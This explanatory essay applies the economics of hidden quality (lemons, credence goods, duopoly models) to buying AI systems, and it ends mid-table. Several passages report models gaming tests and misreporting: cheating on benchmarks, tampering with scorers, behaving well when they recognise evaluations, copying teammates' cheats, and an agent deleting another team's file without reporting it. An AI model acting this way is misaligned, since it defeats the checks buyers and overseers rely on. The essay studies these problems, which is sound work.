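# Market Outcomes When Buyers Cannot Inspect the Internals of AI Systems

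## What can a buyer of an AI system not see, and why does it matter to a market?

Firms and consumers buy AI systems much as they buy other software, by comparing prices, watching a demonstration and perhaps running a trial. But a modern AI system's behaviour emerges from training on large amounts of data and is not written line by line. Neither the code nor a short trial reliably shows what the system will pursue in use or what faults it has. Economists have studied markets with hidden quality since 1970, and in 2025 and 2026 several of them turned to AI. They ask whether competition and profit lead sellers to supply systems that do what buyers want, or systems that only appear to when sold.

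A software company wants to buy an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out long tasks with little supervision. Two sellers each demonstrate one, and both agents write working code at the same speed and for the same price. After the purchase, one would use all of its computing capacity for the company's work, while the other would use some of it to get programs past automated tests without solving the underlying problem. The company cannot tell which is which, so it has no reason to pay more for the better agent, and that agent's seller earns nothing extra for whatever it spent on improving it.

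### What "inspecting" an AI system could mean

A buyer who asks to inspect an AI system could be asking for its files, an understanding of those files, or a chance to watch the system work, and getting one of these does not give the buyer the others.

The most important files are the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the system responds. Some developers publish them. Anyone can download and modify such an "open-weight" model, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists. Buyers of closed commercial systems usually don't get the weights; they send requests over the internet and receive answers.

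A buyer can have every file of an AI system, including the model's weights, and still not know what the system pursues. A skilled programmer can, at least in principle, find the line in an ordinary program that sends customer data to a third party, but a language model consists of billions of numbers, with information about any one thing spread across very many of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output, and their techniques for doing so require major simplifying assumptions.

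Buyers who cannot inspect a system's internals have to judge it by its behaviour. Economists would call a demonstration a signal, meaning something observable that is correlated with a hidden trait. The signal can be weak. The Washington think tank CSIS points out in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that some behaviours appear only over time, under long-running goals or conflicting instructions. A short demonstration will miss them. Tests and audits can do better, though some systems can now detect when they are being tested.

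### Misalignment

A misaligned AI system pursues something other than what its user or owner (the buyer, once the system is in use) wants, even when it is not malfunctioning. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, also distinguishes misalignment from malfunction, using a model where an AI agent splits its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task. A debugging attempt that simply fails does not count as diversion. The agent diverts capacity only when it uses it for the unauthorised task because of the score it gets there.

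Definitions of alignment differ in whether they concern a system's goals or its behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. The difference matters to a buyer because two systems can behave identically in every situation the buyer has tried and differently in one it has not.

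Misalignment can arise by accident, because developers train a system by rewarding it and no reward covers every situation, just as no employment contract does. Hadfield and Koh conclude that although AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) identifies information gaps between the people who give instructions and the system that acts on them as a second source. Misalignment can also be deliberate. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, discuss "shadow principals", such as advertisers or model providers, whose interests an agent quietly favours while appearing to work for its user.

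Researchers disagree about whether current AI systems have stable goals. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models behaved as if they were maximising expected utility, and other work that questions whether those preferences are stable or steerable. The market argument requires only that systems differ in what they do for their owners and that buyers cannot see the difference.

### Search, experience and credence goods

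Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a search good, such as clothes, by looking at it before purchase, and an experience good, such as wine, by using it (both examples are from Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Phillip Nelson introduced these two categories in 1970. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added a third, the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after using it. Car repair is the standard example, because the customer can see that the car runs again but does not know whether it needed the new part.

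An AI system is partly a search good, partly an experience good and partly a credence good. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) observe in *AI as a Credence Good* that users can usually see the price, speed and interface, but often cannot verify reliability even after use. For example, an answer may contain invented citations, or a program may fail only in rare cases. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) also write in *When Life Gives You AI* that users often cannot verify quality before or after use. Misalignment is probably harder to verify than ordinary error. A bug may eventually cause a crash, but if a system diverts computing capacity from its owner's task, the owner sees a somewhat larger computing bill and has no faithful system doing the same job to compare it with.

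The category matters because repeat custom is the usual remedy for hidden quality. A customer who dislikes a wine buys another brand next time, but the buyer of a credence good may never find out that its quality was poor. There is some evidence that sellers respond to this. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to receive one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's family member. Physicians may differ from other patients in other ways, but the gap is what one would expect if surgeons recommend fewer unnecessary operations to people who can judge the recommendation.

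### Adverse selection: Akerlof's market for lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how hidden quality can push good products out of a market altogether. His example was used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a defective one), but the argument also applies to AI. Suppose half the AI systems on offer are sound and half are unsound. A sound system is worth 100 to a buyer and costs its seller 70 to supply. An unsound one is worth 20 and costs 10. Each seller knows which kind it has, while buyers know only the proportions.

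If buyers could tell the two kinds apart, both would sell, the sound ones for between 70 and 100 and the unsound ones for between 10 and 20. Each pair of systems, one of each kind, would create a gain of 30 + 10 = 40 for buyers and sellers to share. Since buyers cannot tell them apart, both kinds must sell at the same price. A system picked at random is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 to buyers on average, so they will offer no more than that. At 60, the seller of a sound system would lose 10 on every sale, so it withdraws. Buyers can work this out and conclude that any system still on offer is unsound, so the price falls to 20 or less. Because only unsound systems sell, the gain per pair drops from 40 to 10.

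This is adverse selection, in which good products leave the market because buyers cannot distinguish them from bad ones and pay only for average quality. Akerlof stressed that the cost of dishonesty therefore includes both the money that cheated customers lose and the honest business that no longer takes place.

The outcome depends on the numbers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in *Markets with Asymmetric Information*, its background paper for the economics prize that Akerlof shared that year, gives the general condition. Good sellers leave when

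$$v_H > \lambda w_L + (1-\lambda) w_H$$

where $v_H$ is what a good unit is worth to its seller (here, the 70 it costs to supply), $w_L$ and $w_H$ are what bad and good units are worth to buyers, and $\lambda$ is the share of bad units. With the figures above, sound sellers stay if at least 62.5% of systems are sound, because 0.625 × 100 + 0.375 × 20 = 70. Even then the market rewards the wrong people. At a price of 70 the seller of a sound system breaks even and the seller of an unsound one makes 60. If sellers can choose which kind to build, the sound share is unlikely to stay where it is.

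The same arithmetic gives a first estimate of how good a buyer's information has to be. If every sound system passes a test and an unsound system passes with probability $b$, then, starting from equal numbers, the sound share among systems that pass is $1/(1+b)$. This share reaches 62.5% when $b$ is 0.6, so a test that catches only two in five unsound systems would bring the sound sellers back. The requirement is sensitive to cost. If a sound system cost 95 to supply instead of 70, the test would have to catch 14 in 15 unsound systems. The estimate also assumes that sellers have not learned to build unsound systems that pass.

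Akerlof also constructed a case in which nothing sells. Suppose quality $x$ is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality $x$ is worth $x$ to its owner and $1.5x$ to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. At any price $p$ up to 2, owners offer only the cars with quality below $p$. Those cars have an average quality of $p/2$, so on average they are worth $0.75p$ to a buyer, which is less than the price. At a price above 2, owners offer every car, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, which is again less than the price.

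### Moral hazard and externality

Adverse selection concerns what a product already is when the parties make a deal, while moral hazard concerns what somebody does afterwards, out of sight. For example, a seller might cut back on safety work once it has the contract. The hidden actions can also be the AI agent's, as in Pinter's model. Pinter assumes that the owner knows the agent's objective and correctly anticipates its response, but cannot enforce how it uses its capacity. The agent still diverts capacity because its objective gives weight to something besides the firm's profit. This requires neither a hidden type of agent nor laziness, the textbook reason for an employee to shirk.

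An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems used to make intimate images of people without their consent, where the harm falls on the victims rather than on the developer or the user. In Pinter's model, diversion across the whole economy raises the probability of a loss that hits all firms, and each investor in AI takes that probability as given. Better information for buyers would not fix this, because a buyer who knew exactly what its agent was doing would still count only its own share of the damage.

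### Faults the seller knows and faults nobody knows

In Akerlof's argument, "only the seller knows" how good a used car is, because the owner has learned about it by driving it. The credence-goods literature similarly assumes an informed seller, such as a mechanic who has looked under the bonnet. Dulleck and Kerschbamer report that every model they surveyed assumes either that the customer can verify which repair took place or that the result is verifiable and the mechanic is liable for it. A buyer of an AI system may have neither protection, and the seller may not have a useful understanding of the system's internals.

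Some faults in AI systems fit Akerlof's assumption that sellers know about defects buyers can't see. Developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up during development and how the system did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. A seller also knows whether it has tuned a shopping agent to favour an advertiser.

Sellers may also be unaware of some faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates gaps in scientific understanding from information that developers hold back, and notes that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. Hadfield and Koh describe a case in which researchers trained a language model further to write insecure code, and it then also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin, which nobody had trained it to do. A firm that adapted a model for a narrow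 purpose could sell it with a comparable fault without knowing. Casper and colleagues list research on faster risk identification as a priority, to avoid the release of models with risks that their developers don't know about.

The problem is different when sellers cannot judge quality either. Akerlof showed that trade goes ahead if buyers and sellers have the same estimates of quality. Suppose, in the earlier example, that every system costs 40 to supply and neither side can tell which half are sound. Buyers will pay up to 60 and sellers will accept anything above 40, so every system sells. But half the buyers receive a system worth 20 that cost 40 to supply, even though no seller has misled anyone. If an unsound system did damage, so that it was worth −40 to its buyer, the average value would fall to 30, which is below cost, and sound systems would go unsold too.

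Whether the seller knows the system's quality also affects which remedies can work. Honesty, or a rule that forces it, solves the problem if the seller knows, but an honest seller that doesn't know can only report its own uncertainty. Costly signalling also depends on the seller's knowledge. The economist Michael Spence showed that good sellers can sometimes set themselves apart by doing something expensive that bad sellers would find more expensive still, but a seller has to know which kind it is to decide whether to signal. A guarantee is more promising because a seller can offer one without knowing which systems will fail. However, it pays out only on faults that are discovered, and many faults in a credence good never are.

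Most real sellers are probably somewhere in between. They cannot read a system's objective, but they have seen far more of its behaviour than any customer has. They also decide how hard to look, and a seller that must disclose whatever it finds, and expects disclosure to lower the price, has a reason not to search.

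## What can a buyer find out before purchase?

A buyer who cannot read an AI system's objective can still gather evidence about its behavior from published benchmarks, a trial, the seller's documents, outside evaluators and sometimes the weights. The seller has every test result and transcript. An evaluator has what the seller agreed to show it, and the buyer has what the seller and evaluator publish, plus the results of any tests it can afford to run.

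### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can use it to compare models. Buyers can usually read the results for free because developers, governments, universities and testing firms pay to produce them. The headline score is normally the share of tasks a model gets right on a single try, which can leave out a lot about how the model performs.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, ran every question six times on each model. They used those runs to estimate single-try accuracy and a stricter score, the chance that a model gives four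 correct answers out of four to each of the four questions in a family. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter score.

Small differences in accuracy between models also become large differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency. Some of this gap arises because one wrong answer in 16 fails the whole family, but the size of that effect depends on how errors are distributed. If errors were random, a model with 97.8% accuracy would get all 16 runs right only $0.978^{16} \approx 70\%$ of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra has that accuracy but scored 92.4%, because most of its errors fall on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. A buyer can find and work around errors like these. Intermittent errors are harder to catch, and they accounted for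 roughly half of the shortfall in consistency across the 18 models.

These error rates don't apply directly to ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so the test overstates how often models get easy things wrong.

Accuracy is only indirect evidence about misalignment. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety firm Gray Swan, provides more direct evidence. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, which here means cheating to get an ordinary task counted as done, for example by tampering with the scorer. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another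 team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan publishes the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Across 20 models, this ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The table combines the two sets of results for five models.

| Model | Correct on a single try (Kelly and colleagues) | Correct on all 16 runs (Kelly and colleagues) | Runs with cheating (Gray Swan) |
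|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% | 62.8% |

The rankings agree, so accuracy is a rough guide to honesty, at least among these five. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon are half a point apart on single tries and about one point apart on consistency, yet Neon cheated about seven times as often. The developer's name isn't a reliable guide either, since Google's three models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

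Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which is an advantage over a public benchmark. But the benchmark has only 25 scenarios. If a model cheats in just one kind of situation out of a hundred, a random draw of 25 would miss it 78% of the time ($0.99^{25} \approx 0.78$), however often Gray Swan repeated each scenario. The scenarios are also ordinary, low-stakes tasks. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That seems plausible, but the benchmark cannot confirm it.

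Other benchmarks have more basic problems, such as wrong official answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge, and found that the official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered one of these correctly would be marked wrong.

Cheating can also inflate the scores that buyers take as evidence of competence. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited the records of all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution or reading the answer from a file in the test infrastructure. Without the cheated passes, the success rate was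 26.1%. For some models, the score that counted cheated passes was as much as five times the score that excluded them. The harshest instructions against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to.

Estimates of how common such cheating is vary widely, partly because auditors miss cases. According to Kouremetis, NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs it checked from one cybersecurity benchmark, and cautions that its review tool may have missed some cases. The cheating figures in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, are lower bounds for the same reason.

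### Trial use

A trial tests the system on the buyer's own kind of work, which no public benchmark does. The buyer has to supply the fees, the computing and the time of someone who can tell good work from bad.

Suppose a company gives an agent 300 tasks and finds no failures. If the agent's true failure rate is $p$ and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean trial is $(1-p)^{300}$. At a failure rate of 1% this comes to 4.9%. The company can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it cannot rule out anything lower. After $n$ clean tests, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at that confidence level solves

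$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A 1% failure rate could matter a great deal, because an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a month would fail about 100 times. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, the company would need to run about 30,000 tests without a failure.

The calculation also requires the tests to be independent and to resemble real use. Twelve repeats of the same 25 tasks make 300 runs, but if the agent either always fails a given task or never does, the company has only 25 independent results, and the limit rises from 1% to about 11%. Variants of a task are much more informative than repeats. In the 12 best models that Kelly and colleagues tested, failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants (the correlation within families of variants was 0.09 to 0.20), so each variant is nearly a fresh test. But this also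 means that success on one version of a task is weak evidence of success on the next.

So far this assumes that the buyer notices every failure and that the system behaves in the trial as it would in use. Both assumptions are doubtful. Let $d$ be the share of failures that the buyer would detect, and let $r$ be the share of tests that the system recognises as tests and therefore handles well. The failure rate that shows up in the trial is then $p(1-r)d$, so the limit after $n$ clean tests becomes

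$$p \approx \frac{3}{n(1-r)d}.$$

If the buyer catches half of all failures and the system recognises half of the tests and avoids failing on those, 300 clean tests rule out only failure rates above about 4%. Clean tests cannot rule out any failure rate if the system recognises all of them.

There is good reason to think that $r$ is above zero for some current models. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the safety evaluator Apollo Research, its work with OpenAI has shown that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. A buyer can't measure $r$ directly. It can make a trial look more like real work by using live tasks and not announcing when the trial ends, but it can't be sure how well this works.

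The buyer can do more about $d$, by checking how the agent reached a result as well as the result itself. Asking the agent is a poor substitute. All five models that AISI put through its cybersecurity tests took banned shortcuts, and when asked afterwards, they said less than half the time that this was wrong, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

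Even an imperfect trial can change the market outcome, though. In the earlier lemons example, where half the systems were unsound, a test had to catch only two in five unsound systems to bring sellers of sound systems back. If an unsound system misbehaves on 1% of tasks and the buyer notices each time, a trial of 51 tasks is enough. In the harder version, where sound systems cost 95 to supply and the test had to catch 14 in 15, the trial would need 270 tasks. If the systems recognise nine tests in ten and behave well on those, the trials would need roughly 510 and 2,700 tasks. That is expensive for a small customer but affordable for a large one. Even a trial of 2,700 tasks would almost certainly miss a fault that causes enormous damage but appears only once in a million tasks.

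The setting can change an agent's behaviour as much as the task does. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat cheated too. On a new problem with no record of teammates' work, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. A company that tests one agent and then deploys 50 on shared work has therefore tested something rather different from what it will use.

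### The seller's documents

When developers release a new model, they often publish a system card that describes the tests they ran and what they found. The developer, as the seller, chooses and pays for these tests and decides what to publish. The card can still be worth reading because it may contain results from internal tests that no customer could run.

A card's omissions can matter more than its errors. Kouremetis points out that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave pass rates near 100% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, without an audit for cheating. This doesn't show that the model cheated, but a reader of the card can't tell whether it did. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a similar problem with the alignment benchmarks that companies report. It is hard to tell whether a model scores well because it is honest or because training taught it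 to game the benchmark.

Occasionally an outsider can compare the seller's account with the evidence behind it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' or developers' work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, and thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment tests were. The model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and the tests had missed some minor misaligned behaviour that METR knew of, which suggested they might have missed more.

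METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Customers who buy at launch don't have that evidence, and in effect they run an unpaid trial for later customers.

The public version of a seller's document can also sound more certain than the private one. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version, concluded that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risks were low. The dispute was about the pace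 of research rather than product quality, but sellers face the same temptation to round in their own favour when describing their products.

### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can see evidence that customers cannot, and has less reason than the seller to present it favourably. Until recently, evaluators mostly tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. Some of the worst risks can arise while a developer uses a model internally, many depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself, and a finished model may recognise that it is being tested. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began to let evaluators work inside the company, on different terms.

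Anthropic went first, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's stated reason for not simply publishing everything is that some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors.

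For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore learn METR's conclusions and how much of the support is missing, but can't check most of the reasoning.

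OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Chief executive Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

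Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks, Transluce's staff can examine a few models, selected internal alignment tests, transcripts of earlier runs and the models' raw chains of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers). OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, and Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

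Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. METR's first assignment at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that existing tests may have missed.

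Evaluators' independence depends partly on who pays them. Transluce takes no fee for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce received no money from AI companies in 2025, but 32% of its revenue came from personal donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The donations came without conditions, and disclosing them goes beyond what most industries do. Still, a buyer might reasonably question the independence of an evaluator that gets more than a third of its income from people who work at the companies it evaluates. Goodfire's role is even less independent, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

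These assessments are useful but only somewhat relevant to somebody choosing an AI agent. They take weeks or months, cover a few models from two companies and concentrate on loss of control and catastrophic risk. They are unlikely to show whether an agent wastes a tenth of its computing capacity on an accounting task. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Fixing faults early is good for customers, but a published finding may describe a model that has since changed. Where a company has redacted the evidence, the buyer has to take the evaluator's judgement on trust, which makes the evaluation something of a credence good too.

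### Open weights and interpretability

With an open-weight model, a buyer can run as many tests as it likes without the seller watching, keep the same version for years, and record what happens inside the model as it runs. To do this, the buyer must pay for hardware and skilled staff or hire another company to host the model.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models, which buyers can examine more freely, fared worst in Gray Swan's tests. This is probably due more to which developers release weights, and how much they spend on safety training, than to openness itself. Still, it leaves buyers with an awkward choice between freer examination and better test results.

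Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, can give researchers clues about particular behaviours, but at the end of 2026 they still cannot reliably use it to read a model's objective from its weights. The OpenAI pilot is a fair indication of this. Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals there to monitor and debug training runs and to improve alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research and Transluce, which will assess alignment, plan to work largely from transcripts, training records, experiments and chains of thought. Experts with this much access would hardly need to infer an objective from behaviour if they could read it directly, and an ordinary buyer is in a much weaker position than they are.

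### Is the delivered model the one that evaluators tested?

Each source of information so far describes a specific model with specific settings. Buyers of hosted models, however, send requests to a model name, and the provider decides which model and settings to use.

The model behind a name can change without anybody intending to deceive. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions, but left it out of the main evaluation because the provider had by then retired it and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A customer who had carefully tested the older model and kept using its name would have been relying on tests of a different model. The replacement may well have been better on average, but it could still have behaved differently on the tasks the customer had checked.

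A model's performance also depends on its settings. Many models let the customer choose how much reasoning to pay for, and published rankings tend to use a high setting. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the setting, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score fell from 80.5% to 63.1%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell from 67.6% to 35.3%. Buyers of a product built on someone else's model may not know which setting, or even which model, the product's maker chose.

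Deliberate substitution is more worrying. A company that resells access to a model, or hosts an open-weight one, pays for computing on every request. It could save money by secretly serving a smaller model or a compressed copy, and the customer sees only the answers. A buyer can't infer from this incentive how often substitution happens, but can work out how hard it would be to detect.

A buyer can use test questions to detect whether a host has substituted a weaker model, but needs many more questions when the two models are close in accuracy. The highest and lowest single-try scores in *Humanity's First Exam* are 97.8% and 68.7%. If the genuine model had the first score and the substitute had the second, the buyer could ask 12 questions and raise the alarm at two or more wrong answers. This would catch the substitute about 93% of the time and falsely accuse an honest host about 3% of the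 time. If the substitute instead scored 96.8%, like the fourth-placed model, the buyer would need about 1,500 independent questions to have an 80% chance of catching it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A buyer can do better by comparing the wording of many answers, since two models with the same accuracy often write differently.

For an open-weight model, the buyer can run the published weights, or pay somebody else to, and compare the outputs with the host's. For a closed model, only the seller has the original, so the buyer can do little more than keep a private set of questions and repeat them from time to time. The buyer would then detect a change, but would not learn whether the first version was the one described in the system card. A dishonest host that recognises the checks could also answer them with the genuine model and serve everyone else a cheaper one. This is the problem of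 $r$ again, except that the host, rather than the AI, recognises the test.

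## Do rival sellers invest in quality that buyers cannot verify?

Making an AI system more reliable costs the seller money even if no buyer notices, but the seller earns more only if some buyers do. Zhang and colleagues model two competing sellers who face this problem and choose what quality to build. Akerlof instead took the mix of good and bad cars as given.

### The credence-good duopoly

Two AI providers serve a fixed number of users. Some users prefer one provider for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a familiar interface. The model represents these preferences by spreading users evenly along a line of length 1 with a provider at each end. Using a provider at distance $z$ lowers a user's payoff by $tz$, so a larger $t$ makes users less willing to switch.

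Each firm first chooses low or high quality. A high-quality system reduces its user's losses from errors by $v$ on average, but it is slower, which lowers its value to the user by $\ell$. It costs the firm $c$ more per user to run, plus a fixed amount $F$ to develop. A high-quality firm can then buy certification, such as an outside audit or a standardised test report. Finally, both firms set prices.

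The firms see each other's choices, and every user sees the prices and speeds. Certificates are always truthful, but only a share $\lambda$ of users understand the reliability information in them. The others choose as if the reliability gain were zero. The firm can raise $\lambda$ from a starting level $\lambda_0$ to $\lambda_0 + \rho x$ by spending $kx^2/2$ on certification. On average, users value the better system $\Delta = \lambda v - \ell$ more than the other, although it is worth $v - \ell$ more.

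Suppose that only one firm chooses high quality. If each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's, the prices and the high-quality firm's market share $s$ are

$$p_H = t + \frac{\Delta + 2c}{3}, \qquad p_L = t + \frac{c - \Delta}{3}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\Delta - c}{6t}.$$

The profits are

$$\Pi_H = 2ts^2 - \frac{k}{2}x^2 - F, \qquad \Pi_L = 2t(1-s)^2.$$

If both firms choose low quality, they split the market and earn $t/2$ each. If both choose high quality, they still split the market, so neither gains an advantage from its development spending, and each earns $t/2 - F$.

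Comparing these profits gives two thresholds for the development cost. Let $x^*$ be the most profitable amount of certification and $s^*$ the resulting market share. Then

$$F_H = 2t(s^*)^2 - \frac{k}{2}(x^*)^2 - \frac{t}{2}, \qquad F_L = \frac{t}{2} - 2t(1-s^*)^2.$$

- Both firms choosing low quality is an equilibrium if $F \ge F_H$, because neither gains by upgrading alone.
- Both choosing high quality is an equilibrium if $F \le F_L$, because neither gains by dropping back.
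- One firm choosing each quality is an equilibrium if $F_L \le F \le F_H$.

$F_L$ can exceed $F_H$. When it does, and the development cost falls between them, each firm does best by matching its rival's quality, so the market could settle with both firms at high quality or both at low quality.

The quality trap appears when we compare these choices with the benefit to society. Relative to two low-quality firms, one high-quality firm changes total welfare by

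$$s(v - \ell - c) - t\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 - \frac{k}{2}x^2 - F.$$

This includes the full $v$ for everyone who uses the better system, because they make fewer errors whether or not they understood the certificate. The second term is the loss from moving some users to a provider that suits them less. Let $F_W$ be the highest development cost at which some amount of certification makes the whole expression positive. If $F$ is above both $F_H$ and $F_L$ but below $F_W$, both firms choose low quality even though society would be better off if one of them upgraded.

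### A worked case

Suppose a market has one million users, with $t = 10$, $v = 10$, $\ell = 1$ and $c = 1$, all in dollars per user. Developing the reliable system costs $2 million. At the start, 20% of users understand claims about reliability. Raising that share by $x$ costs $10x^2$ million dollars, so an increase of ten percentage points costs $100,000.

When both firms sell low-quality systems, each earns $5 million. If one firm upgraded alone, it would pay for enough certification to raise the share of users who understand the certificate to 38%. It would charge $11.59 against its rival's $9.41 and win 84% of those users and 34% of the rest, or 53% overall. It would earn $5.6 million after running costs, but certification would cost $0.3 million and development $2 million. That would leave $3.3 million, less than it earns now, so it doesn't upgrade.

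Society would nevertheless gain $1.9 million from the upgrade, because users would gain $4.2 million and the two firms together would lose $2.3 million. An upgrade by both firms would be worth $4 million, but it wouldn't last because each firm would earn $3 million and could earn $4.4 million by going back to low quality.

The table shows how the thresholds, in millions of dollars, move with the share of users who understand reliability before any firm buys certification.

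| Users who understand at the start | $F_H$ | $F_L$ | $F_W$ | Outcome when development costs $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.39 | −0.12 | 3.77 | Both low |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.57 | 4.04 | Both low |
| 40% | 1.02 | 1.21 | 4.29 | Both low |
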